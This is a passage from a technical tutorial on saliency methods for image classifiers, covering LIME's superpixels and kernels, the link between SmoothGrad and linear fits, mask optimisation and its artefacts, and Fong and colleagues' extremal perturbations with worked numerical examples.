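Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results partly to regions that follow the structure of the document. The number of regions seems to matter more for agreement between runs. The 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most stable, while adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them much less stable. Each extra region adds another weight to estimate from the same number of copies. Even the text boxes left almost half of the variation in the scores unexplained, so a stable map can still come from a poor fit.

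The regions also determined whether LIME revealed a shortcut. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that give away their type, and earlier studies found that classifiers lose accuracy when the codes are hidden. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the background. Someone checking for a suspected shortcut, such as a code or a ruler beside a mole, should therefore draw a region around it by hand.

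### The fill

The zero weight in the linear example suggests that LIME's default fill will miss plain, evenly coloured objects, because replacing such an object with its average colour hardly changes the image. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills, including black and several average colours, on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid first. LIME did rank it first when an inpainter filled the removed regions. They note that a superpixel's outline can also reveal what was inside it.

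Inpainting nearly tripled the running time, to about 12 seconds, and made the explanations slightly less stable. How an inpainter fills a region depends on which other regions are missing, whereas an average colour is always the same.

### How many copies, and how stable the result is

A linear model with 49 regions has 50 unknowns, counting the intercept, so 50 copies are barely enough to determine it. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) show the effect in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, which compares more than 300 combinations of regions, masks and formulas on 1,000 ImageNet images. They removed pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference between the average scores. With 50 random masks, LIME's regression reached 6.8% and the averaging formula of RISE reached 16.0%. With 400 masks the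 regression was slightly ahead, at 24.1% against 22.9%, and with 4,000 to 8,000 the two were almost equal. This fits the formula above, in which LIME's weights and the RISE values rank the regions identically once there are enough copies and all count equally.

Studies of repeated runs disagree about how stable LIME is:

- Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 ImageNet images ten times with the default settings. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, which leaves out any others that reach the top ten in a single run.
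- Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show an image for which two random seeds gave explanations with a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 copies.
- *SAM* (2020) reports that LIME's maps often change with the random seed, and also with the number of copies.
- *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast cancer data. Only three features were consistently among the top five.

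Part of the disagreement may come from the kernel, the function that gives each copy its weight. Garreau and Mardaoui describe a default weight of exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels kept, and the width ν is 0.25. A copy with half of its superpixels missing has a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues write the weight as exp(−r/σ²), where r is the number of superpixels removed and σ is also 0.25. Removing one superpixel then gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and removing 10 out of 20 gives about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the copies have almost no effect on the fit, and the penalty pulls the fitted weights towards zero. A kernel width of 0.25 is therefore meaningless without the distance formula.

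Tan and colleagues propose drawing each mask with probability proportional to its weight, so that every copy counts equally. For σ = 1, this means keeping each superpixel with probability 0.73. The average converges to the same explanation with far fewer copies.

The milder kernel, by contrast, does little to keep the fit local. With 60 superpixels, about three quarters of the copies lose between 26 and 34 of them, and the weights of these copies range only from about 0.39 to 0.61. The map then mostly describes how the network responds when about half of the image is missing. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) warns that explanations become less meaningful as the number of superpixels grows, although tracing an object's outline takes tens or even hundreds of them.

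It is sensible to run LIME with several seeds, double the number of copies if the top regions change, and report R² with the map. The theory gives no useful number of copies to aim for. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee requires a number that grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), and the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. They acknowledge that the guarantee is a poor guide in such cases.

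### When a linear fit equals SmoothGrad

A linear fit can give exactly the same map as SmoothGrad, the average gradient over noisy copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* for a variant they call C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the raw inputs instead of removing regions, weights all copies equally and has no penalty.

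Let a be a noisy copy of x, with mean x and covariance matrix Σ. Σ is σ² times the identity matrix if each pixel gets independent noise of standard deviation σ. Let cov(a, f(a)) be the list of covariances between each pixel's value and the score f(a).

The linear fit minimises the average of (w·a + b − f(a))²:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x, where E is the average over the noise.
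2. Substituting this leaves the average of (w·(a − x) − (f(a) − E[f(a)]))².
3. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), so w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

The expected SmoothGrad map is E[∇f(a)], the integral of ∇f(a) × p(a), where p is the Gaussian density:

1. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, which gives minus the integral of f(a) × ∇p(a). The boundary terms vanish because p falls off so quickly.
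2. For a Gaussian, ∇p(a) = −Σ⁻¹(a − x) p(a).
3. The integral is therefore Σ⁻¹ E[(a − x) f(a)], which again equals Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

SmoothGrad and the linear fit give the same result for f(x) = max(0, x) at x = 0. Half of the noisy copies are positive, where the slope is 1, and half are negative, where it is 0, so SmoothGrad gives 0.5. For the linear fit, the covariance is the average of a × max(0, a), which is half the average of a², or σ²/2. Dividing by σ² also gives 0.5.

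The score can have kinks, as in this example, but not jumps. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has a slope of zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns 0, while the linear fit has a slope of about 0.40/σ. The equality therefore fails for models such as random forests, whose output changes in steps.

The theorem's equality depends on using the same Gaussian copies for both methods, so it doesn't cover standard image LIME, which uses superpixels and on-off masks. In the three-feature example, SmoothGrad gives the two redundant features 0.08 each, while a fit to on-off masks gives them 0.5 each. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, therefore goes too far in concluding from the theorem that the choice between perturbation and gradients is, on average, not a meaningful way to distinguish methods.

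### How much the map can change between similar images

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that similar images get similar expected maps. If G is the largest size that the gradient can have, moving the image by a small distance changes the expected map by at most a constant times

(G / σ) × distance

Doubling the noise level therefore halves the limit. By the equality, it applies to the Gaussian linear fit as well as to SmoothGrad.

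The published constant of one half is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient is −1 or 1, so G = 1. The smoothed gradient at x is the probability that a noisy copy is positive minus the probability that it is negative. At x = 0 it changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.5/σ. The proof loses a factor of 2 when it converts the difference between two probability densities into a standard distance between distributions. Restoring that factor gives a constant of 1 and leaves the scaling with G/σ unchanged.

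This guarantee applies to the average over infinitely many copies. A map computed from a finite number of copies also contains sampling noise, which can differ between two similar images. The guarantee doesn't extend to image LIME, where a slight change to the photograph can move the superpixel boundaries.

### The number of samples each method needs

The two methods share an expected map but need very different numbers of copies to estimate it. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of copies sufficient for SmoothGrad grows with log d, where d is the number of inputs, while the number sufficient for the linear fit grows with d log d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so log d is about 12 and d log d is about 1.8 million. The bounds also depend on the noise level and the accuracy required, so these figures are not sample counts.

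A forward pass returns only one score, whereas a backward pass returns a derivative for every input. Fitting a linear model with 150,528 weights and an intercept therefore takes at least 150,529 forward passes before the solution is unique. Superpixels make LIME practical by reducing the unknowns to about a hundred.

Agarwal and colleagues used small networks and tables with 2 to 15 features in their experiments. The two maps nearly matched after about 100 copies, but SmoothGrad settled faster and changed less between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad is the better choice for a map of individual pixels whenever gradients are available.

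## Optimising a mask and avoiding artefacts

RISE and LIME try random masks and average the results. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead search for a single mask, using the network's gradients to decide which parts of the image to remove. This search can end at an artefact, a mask pattern that changes the score by exploiting a quirk of the network rather than by hiding evidence.

### Explanations as predictions

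Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs, such as "the classifier labels an image 'robin' exactly when it shows a robin" or "rotating an image by up to 15 degrees leaves the label unchanged". We can test a rule on new images, and the share of cases in which it fails measures how unfaithful it is. The rotation rule with an angle of zero degrees is always true but useless, so they look for the most informative rule that still holds, such as the one with the largest angle.

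For a saliency map, the rule is that removing a certain region of a single image makes the score drop sharply. The smallest such region gives the most informative rule. In the paper's opening example, blurring the region the method found lowers GoogLeNet's probability for "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi call the two possible searches games:

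- Deletion: minimise λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(m⊗x)
- Preservation: minimise λ × Σm − f(m⊗x)

The sums run over all the values of the mask. Since 1 means "keep", a deletion mask marks the important region with values near 0. The constant λ is a penalty per pixel. In deletion, removing an extra pixel improves the objective only if it lowers the score by more than λ.

Either game can give the smaller region. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a photograph of seals in which parts of one seal's face were enough for a confidence above 90%, while deletion had to cover a much larger region to remove all the evidence for seals. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by contrast, reports that deletion generally gives the sparser masks. Both results are possible because deletion has to remove every copy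 of redundant evidence, but when the network needs several parts together, removing one of them is enough.

Fong and Vedaldi mostly use deletion because, as they explain in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, an image always contains some evidence to delete, whereas a score that is already low is hard to raise without creating artefacts. They judged the maps by eye. For time series, *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) found preservation better on most measures. Deletion is harder to define there because it is unclear how far the prediction should move, whereas with a classifier the aim is a low probability.

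### Gradient descent on the mask

The method improves one mask step by step:

1. Apply the current mask to the image and run the network.
2. Backpropagate from the score to the pixels and on to the mask, which gives the derivative of the score with respect to each mask value.
3. Add the derivative of the penalty, move every mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and keep the values between 0 and 1.
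4. Repeat.

If the fill is a constant colour, the derivative of the score with respect to a mask value is the pixel's gradient times the difference between the pixel and the fill, summed over the colour channels. With a black fill and nothing yet removed, this is the gradient times the input. Later steps compute gradients on partly masked images, where a saturated score may again respond to changes in the pixels.

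The result can depend on the starting mask. Take the earlier example f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃ at (1, 1, 0.4), with λ = 0.3. If the search starts with everything kept, the score's derivatives with respect to the three mask values are 0, 0 and 0.2. None exceeds λ, so the search removes nothing and the total is 1.2. If it starts with everything removed, the derivatives are 1, 1 and 0.2. The search then restores x₃ and leaves out the redundant pair, for a total of 0.8, the lowest possible.

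This is a good reason to begin with a mask that already suppresses the score. Fong and Vedaldi tried random and uniform starting masks, but got the best results from a circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to lower the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image does. *SAM* points out that the circle biases the search towards certain masks. It tested random starting masks on 1,735 ImageNet images and found that the final masks varied with the random seed, but changing the number of steps made the average insertion score vary 74 times as much as changing the seed did.

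### Two artefacts

Fong and Vedaldi illustrate artefacts with two photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly. In a picture of an espresso cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim, and the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In a picture of a maypole, the mask put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole in place, yet the probability of "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. Neither mask shows where the evidence is, although both would seem excellent judged by the scores alone.

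A mask for a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 values, so the search has a lot of freedom to find such patterns. Many tiny changes in harmful directions can add up to a large effect, as they do in adversarial examples. In one example from Dabkowski and Gal, the mask changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer recognised the cat.

Artefacts also occur when a mask is optimised to preserve the score. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) optimised a mask for a photograph of a barn without a smoothness constraint. The mask's edges formed an artificial barn, which kept the score high.

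### The remedies, term by term

Fong and Vedaldi's full objective for deletion is

λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|^β + average over shifts τ of f(M⊗x_τ)

Here m is a coarse mask, M is the enlarged and blurred version that the method applies to the image, ∇m stands for the differences between neighbouring values of m, and x_τ is the image shifted by τ.

The first term penalises the area the mask removes, which keeps the region small but doesn't make it compact. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which describes a later mask method, notes that an area penalty alone often produces scattered speckles.

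The second term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power β. With β = 1, a rise from 0 to 1 gets the same penalty whether it happens in one step or gradually. Fong and Vedaldi use β = 3, which gives their masks soft edges because a rise over four equal steps gets only 4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16 of the penalty for a single jump.

With a weight of 0.01, this penalty adds 0.01 to the objective for a full jump between two neighbours. Suppressing a probability of 0.96 can offset about 95 such jumps, enough for a few sharp marks in a sky. Faint patterns add even less. A full-strength checkerboard on a 28 by 28 mask would add about 15, but one whose values differ by only 0.1 would add 0.015. The caption to the two pictures fits this calculation, since it lists area and smoothness penalties for both masks, and the weights for the maypole are the same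 as in the final method. These two terms are therefore not enough to prevent artefacts.

The search adjusts only a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values. The method then enlarges this mask by a factor of eight in each dimension and blurs it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. By my calculation, the blur leaves at most a few per cent of a checkerboard's contrast, so it also suppresses most faint patterns.

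**Blur as the fill.** Because blur adds no sharp edges, it is the default fill, with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. (The printed formula multiplies this maximum by m, which would blur the kept pixels. It should be 1 − m.)

At each step, the method randomly shifts the image by 0 to 3 pixels while the mask stays in place. A mask pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels then loses its effect, but a mask that covers a whole spoon still covers most of it.

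These are the default settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Score | GoogLeNet's probability for the class |
| Steps | 300, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.1 |
| Area weight λ₁ | 0.0001 |
| Smoothness weight λ₂ | 0.01, with β = 3 |
| Mask | 28 by 28, enlarged eight times and blurred (σ = 5) |
| Fill | Gaussian blur (σ = 10) |
| Shift | 0 to 3 pixels |

The best evidence that the remedies work comes from a test on 5,000 ImageNet images. Fong and Vedaldi blurred the finished masks further, converted them to on-off masks, and used them to replace parts of each image with a constant colour, noise or blur. The score fell quickly with all three fills. It probably would not have done so if the effect had depended on precise mask values or on the fill used in the search.

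Kolek and colleagues measured artefacts more directly on 500 ImageNet images by counting edges in the masked image that were absent from the original. Masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely many such edges, while smooth masks from the later fixed-area method had almost none. However, this count would probably miss faint patterns like the one on the tabby cat. Smoothness also limits what a mask can show. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask could not separate the child from the harp.

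### What the masks found

The best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "chocolate sauce" with a probability of 0.610. It shows a jar full of sauce and a plate with a spoon, and the mask highlighted the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring one boxed region at a time. Blurring the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at.

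The boxes are good evidence that this prediction depends on the spoon. They do not show that the spoon alone would be enough, although the paper describes it as "minimally sufficient". Showing that would take a preservation search or a picture with only the spoon visible.

The same check can show that another method's map is misleading. In an image where the classifier gave "pickup truck" a probability of 0.717, a variant of Excitation Backprop highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box there raised the probability to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it to 0.018.

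Fong and Vedaldi also drew the tightest box around the brightest parts of each method's maps, blurred its contents and recorded the smallest box that achieved a given share of the drop in score from blurring the whole image. At 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of that drop, the learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average, ahead of six other methods that included occlusion and Grad-CAM. The test favours the learned masks, because the search that produces them optimises almost exactly this quantity and uses the same blur.

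A larger experiment asked which parts of animals matter most. It covered 3,558 images from 76 classes, with the positions of eyes and feet marked by hand. The average mask value was lower around the eyes than around the feet in every class, so the masks removed eyes more than feet. The ratio of the value at the feet to the value at the eyes varied a lot:

| Animals | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
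|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

For bison it was only 1.07. The consistency across classes is decent evidence that GoogLeNet relies more on heads than on feet. It is weaker evidence about eyes in particular, because a smooth mask that removes an eye also removes much of the face. The starting circle may exaggerate the difference, since feet tend to be nearer the edge of a photograph.

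Fong and Vedaldi also computed masks for images they had altered imperceptibly to fool the network. These masks looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on the masks could tell altered images from clean ones 93.6% of the time. Applying the masks to 5,000 altered images restored the network's original answer in 40.6% of cases. An oddly shaped mask can therefore be a sign of a problem with the image or with the search.

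### Where plain occlusion did better

The method did worse at pointing to objects in about 20,000 COCO images. The figures are the percentages of maps whose highest point fell on an object of the right class. In the difficult images, that class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.9 | 17.9 |
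| Gradient | 36.4 | 28.2 |
| Learned mask | 37.5 | 30.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| Smallest effective random circle | 42.3 | 33.9 |
| Occlusion | 44.5 | 36.5 |
| Occlusion with soft, blurred circles | 45.4 | 37.5 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 51.0 | 42.0 |

Fong and Vedaldi did not expect the masks to be competitive, because the smallest region that destroys the score need not be on the object. This can't be the whole explanation, because a crude version of the deletion game beat the optimised mask. For this version, the "smallest effective random circle", they blurred random circles, took the 10% that lowered the score most and pointed to the centre of the smallest of these. They conclude that the principle is sound but their implementation performs poorly.

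Small objects were the main difficulty, and they blame the area and smoothness penalties, which work well for large, clearly visible objects. The way they extracted a point from each mask may also have hurt the results. Many mask values end up exactly at the limit, so several pixels often tie for the highest value, and they averaged the positions of those pixels. If a mask has two separate blobs, the average can fall between them.

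On ImageNet, where most photographs show one large object, boxes drawn from the learned masks located that object more accurately than boxes drawn from occlusion maps. The error was 43.1% to 44.0% for the learned masks, depending on the method for turning maps into boxes, and 48.6% to 51.2% for occlusion. The learned masks used non-default settings, including an area weight ten times larger than the default. With the default settings, their error was 46.0% to 48.4%.

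### Why the weights decide the mask

The objective adds a probability, the amount of removed area and a measure of roughness. Nothing in the problem determines how to weigh removed area against a drop in probability. In 2019, Fong and colleagues criticised the earlier method because these three terms are not commensurate, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them.

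A strip of nine cells in which only cells 4 and 6 contain evidence shows the problem. The score is 0.9 with both, 0.5 with one and 0.1 with neither. The penalty is 0.1 for each removed cell, plus either 0.02 or 0.1 for each boundary between a kept and a removed cell.

| Removed | Score left | Cells removed | Boundaries | Total if a boundary costs 0.02 | Total if a boundary costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
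| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cell 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Cells 4 and 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | **0.38** | 0.70 |
| Cells 4 to 6 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | **0.60** |

With the lower smoothness weight, the best mask removes only the two cells with evidence, but with the higher weight it also removes cell 5, which the network ignores. The network and the remaining score are the same in both cases. We can't use the totals, 0.38 and 0.60, to decide which mask is better, because they were calculated with different smoothness weights.

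Using fixed weights doesn't solve the problem. With the default area weight of 0.0001, the penalty for removing all 784 mask values is only 0.078, which is small compared with an original probability of 0.9. If the original probability is 0.01, however, the penalty for removing more than 100 values exceeds the largest possible drop in probability. The supplement shows masks for 50 photographs of sunglasses, 17 of which have a probability below 0.01. A smaller mask on such an image may reflect the network's low confidence rather than more concentrated evidence. Replacing probabilities with logits or changing the size of the mask also changes the balance between penalty and gain. In experiments on the network's inner layers, Fong and Vedaldi found that smaller masks needed a larger area weight and a smaller smoothness weight.

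Varying the area weight also doesn't always reveal the best region of each size. In the three-feature example, the optimal mask removes all three features at a weight of 0.1, the redundant pair at 0.3, and nothing at 0.6. No weight leads to the removal of x₃ alone, although x₃ is the best single feature to delete.

Some recent methods still use weighted penalties. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) combines a sparsity penalty with total variation, and *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), which applies masks to text, sets the weights of its three penalties to 1. Other methods remove part of the trade-off. *SSplain* (2025), a method for retinal images, makes sparsity a fixed constraint but keeps a weight for smoothness, while *Extremal Contours* (2025) adjusts the area weight automatically during the search. Fong and colleagues fix the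 area in advance and allow only masks that are already smooth, so they only need to optimise the score.

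## Computing an extremal perturbation

An extremal perturbation is the mask with the largest effect on the score among all smooth masks of a given area.

### The definition in two steps

Let a be the share of the image to keep, measured as the average of the mask values, and let M be a fixed set of sufficiently smooth masks. Fong and colleagues first define the best mask of each area:

m_a = the mask in M with area a that maximises f(m⊗x)

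They then choose a target score f₀, such as a fixed fraction of the score for the intact image, and look for the smallest area that reaches it:

a* = the smallest a for which f(m_a⊗x) ≥ f₀

The earlier example f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃ at (1, 1, 0.4) shows both steps. The full score is 1.2. The best single feature to keep is x₁ or x₂, which scores 1.0, and the best pair is x₃ with either of them, which scores 1.2. If the target is the full score, a* is ⅔. If the target is 80% of the full score (0.96), a* is ⅓ and the explanation excludes x₃.

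Sarpong and Commey describe the method as finding the smallest mask of area a, which conflates its two steps. All masks of area a are the same size, so size only matters in the second step.

The second step also rules out smaller masks. Any mask of smaller area b scores at most f(m_b⊗x), which is below the target because a* is the smallest area that reaches it. Fong and colleagues conclude that one extremal mask describes a family of perturbations. They state this for every smaller mask, but the argument covers only masks in M. A rough mask outside M, like the one for the maypole photograph, might reach the target with less area.

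In practice the guarantee is even weaker, because a gradient search may miss the best mask of a given area and can only try a few areas. Suppose it tries 5%, 10% and 20%, and only the 20% mask reaches the target. A 15% mask might also have been enough, or a 10% mask that the search failed to find.

### Preserving, deleting or both

The definition above is the preservation form. For the deletion and hybrid forms, the first step uses their respective objectives, given earlier. For deletion, the second step looks for the smallest area whose removal reduces the score to a chosen low value. In all three forms, mask values near 1 mark the important region, whereas a deletion mask from Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method marks it with values near 0.

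Fong and colleagues use the class's logit as the score. Their code also has a "contrastive" option that replaces it with the gap between that logit and the highest logit of any other class. This suits explaining why the network chose "dog" over "cat", since fur that raises both logits equally doesn't change the gap. It also removes the weakness that Lerma and Lucas found in logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the gap unchanged.

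### Fixing the area by sorting

Gradient descent needs mask values that can change gradually, so the search allows any value from 0 to 1. This makes the area hard to control. In an image of ten pixels with a = 0.2, a mask of 0.2 everywhere has the right total but selects no region. One could count the values close to 1 instead, but that would require choosing a threshold.

Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a reference list, r_a, that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

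R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

For ten pixels and a = 0.2, the reference list is eight zeros and two ones. The flat mask has a penalty of 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6. A mask that has begun to select a region does much better:

| Position after sorting | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
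| Derivative of the penalty | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Its penalty is 0.30, and its values add up to 2.2 rather than 2. Gradient descent moves each value against the penalty's derivative, so it lowers 0.2 and 0.4 and raises 0.7 and 0.9. The penalty reaches zero only when two pixels are at 1 and the other eight are at 0. The penalty therefore both controls the area and drives the mask values towards 0 and 1.

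Gradients can pass through sorting because it only rearranges values. Each sorted value is a copy of one pixel's value, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that pixel and 0 with respect to the others. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong and colleagues explain how PyTorch, the software they use, handles this. Its sorting function also returns the original position of every value, and the backward pass uses these positions to send each derivative back to the right pixel. The penalty doesn't jump when two pixels swap ranks, because their values are equal at that moment, although their derivatives do.

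*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which explains the actions of reinforcement learning agents, describes a 2022 version of this area constraint that sorts the values in the same way but accepts any area between a minimum and a maximum. The 2024 method replaces the constraint with a plain penalty on the sum of the mask, which gave more faithful explanations and faster training. However, that method also needs masks for actions the agent did not choose, and these should be allowed to be empty, which a minimum area forbids. The result is therefore weak evidence about explaining a class that is visible in a photograph.

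### Why a large weight is almost a hard constraint

With the penalty included, the search maximises

f(m⊗x) − λ × R_a(m)

This brings back a weight, λ, which the new definition was meant to avoid. Fong and colleagues reply that λ no longer sets a trade-off, because they make it as large as the numerical computation allows. Let S be the best score of any mask that meets the constraint exactly. A mask with penalty R is preferred only if its score exceeds S by more than λR. If no mask can score more than 30 points above S, a weight of 300 excludes every mask with a penalty above 0.1, including the one in the table, and doubling the weight halves that limit. In the 2017 objective, by contrast, raising the area weight keeps shrinking the mask until nothing is left.

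This argument applies to the best mask, but a gradient search may not find that mask if the weight is large from the start. In the three-feature example with a = ⅔ and a mask that keeps everything, the score's derivatives with respect to the mask values are 0, 0 and 0.2. The three mask values are tied, so the sorting function ranks one of them lowest arbitrarily, and with λ = 300 the penalty's derivative for that one is 600. If x₃ is ranked lowest, the search removes it and keeps both headlights, for a score of 1.0 instead of 1.2.

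Raising the weight gradually gives the score more influence before the choice is settled. Fong and colleagues double the weight twice during the search. In a related search for the most important channels in a network's inner layer, they raise it from 0 to 1,500 over the first half of the steps.

### Smooth masks that still reach full strength

The set M has to exclude the fine patterns that produce artefacts. Blurring a mask smooths it but conflicts with an area penalty that pushes every value towards 0 or 1. Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so a kept pixel next to removed ones ends up below 1.

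Max-convolution avoids the problem. It starts from an array of parameters p, each between 0 and 1, and a kernel k, which is a bump with height 1 at its centre. The mask at pixel u is

m(u) = the largest value of k(u − v) × p(v) over all positions v

Each parameter thus places a bump on the image, scaled by its own value, and the mask takes the height of the tallest bump at each pixel. Here is the difference in one dimension, for a kernel with the values 0.5, 1 and 0.5:

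| Parameters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blur | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Max-convolution | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Fong and colleagues prove two properties, assuming that the kernel stays between 0 and 1 and equals 1 at its centre:

- The mask is never lower than the parameters and never higher than 1. A parameter of 1 therefore gives a mask value of exactly 1.
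- If the kernel never changes by more than K per pixel, neither does the mask.

The first holds because the maximum includes the case v = u, where the product is 1 × p(u), and because no product of numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds 1.

For the second, take two pixels u and u′ with m(u) ≥ m(u′), and let v be the position of the tallest bump at u. Then m(u) = k(u − v) × p(v). The same bump is also a candidate at u′, so m(u′) ≥ k(u′ − v) × p(v). Subtracting gives

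m(u) − m(u′) ≤ p(v) × [k(u − v) − k(u′ − v)] ≤ K × distance between u and u′

The kernel therefore sets the smoothness of every possible mask in advance, and no penalty for roughness is needed.

The mask's smoothness depends on the kernel's size. In the published implementation, Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the default kernel is flat out to 10.5 pixels from its centre and then falls off like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10.5 pixels. Its steepest slope is about 0.058 per pixel, so a mask takes at least 17 pixels to go from 1 to 0. The region where the mask exceeds a given level is a union of discs at least 21 pixels across, so the mask can't contain small bright specks, though it can contain narrow grooves between discs.

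Setting a single parameter to 1 produces a blob with a total mask value of about 1,650 pixels, or 3.3% of a 224 by 224 image, which is large for a distant bird or a mole. *Extremal Contours* objects more generally that smoothing a low-resolution mask suppresses artefacts but reduces fidelity.

### The smooth maximum

The exact maximum has a drawback for gradient descent. At each pixel, only the parameter with the tallest bump receives a gradient, and all the others receive none, even if they are almost as tall. Fong and colleagues replace it with a smooth maximum, a weighted average that favours large values:

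smax = [f₁·exp(f₁/T) + … + f_n·exp(f_n/T)] / [exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_n/T)]

Here f₁ to f_n are the bump heights at one pixel, and the temperature T controls how strongly the largest one dominates. A very high temperature gives the ordinary average, and a very low one gives the maximum. For heights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the result is about 0.79 at 1/T = 2 and almost exactly 1 at 1/T = 20, which is roughly the value used in the paper.

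At that setting, bumps share the gradient only if their heights are nearly equal. If the heights are 1 and 0.95, the smaller bump gets about 7% of the gradient, and if they are 1 and 0.5, it gets almost none.

The two proven properties no longer hold exactly, because a weighted average is lower than the maximum unless all the values are equal. But the error is small; with every parameter at 1 and the default kernel, the mask is about 0.99 across the image.

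### The stack of blurred images

A mask value between 0 and 1 has to mean something for the image. The simplest rule, which *Extremal Contours* uses, mixes the original pixel with a blurred one in proportion to the mask value. At 0.5, the fine detail is then still there at half its contrast. Fong and colleagues instead let the mask set the amount of blur. The pixel at u comes from a copy of the image blurred with a standard deviation of

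σ_max × (1 − m(u))

A value of 1 leaves the pixel sharp, 0 blurs it fully, and 0.5 blurs it with half the maximum standard deviation, which removes most of the fine detail.

The program prepares a set of blurred copies of the image before the search begins, because computing a separate blur for every pixel at every step would be slow. Facebook Research's documentation gives a default of eight levels, with standard deviations of 20, 17.1, 14.3, 11.4, 8.6, 5.7, 2.9 and 0 pixels. For a mask value of 0.5, the program averages the corresponding pixels in the copies blurred by 11.4 and 8.6. This interpolation also provides the gradient, since a slight increase in the mask value moves the pixel towards the sharper copy.

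The maximum blur of 20 pixels is twice the default in the 2017 method, but even a heavy blur leaves broad colours and shapes in place. A preservation mask therefore shows a region that is enough for the score when the rest of the image is blurred. The code can also fade pixels to zero, described in the code as fading to black, although zero is closer to mid-grey with the usual preprocessing.

### The algorithm step by step

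With the default settings of TorchRay, the library that contains the published code, a search on a 224 by 224 image runs as follows:

1. Make the stack of eight blurred copies.
2. For each requested area, create a grid of 32 by 32 parameters, one for every 7 pixels in each direction, and set them all to 1.
3. Turn each grid into a full-size mask by taking the smooth maximum of the bumps at every pixel.
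4. Use the mask to pick the blur level of each pixel. On every second step, mirror the resulting image.
5. Run the network and read off the score.
6. Sort the mask values, average their squared differences from the reference list, multiply by the weight and subtract the result from the score.
7. Backpropagate to the parameters and move them in the direction that raises this total, keeping them between 0 and 1. The learning rate is 0.01, and a momentum of 0.9 averages the gradient over recent steps.
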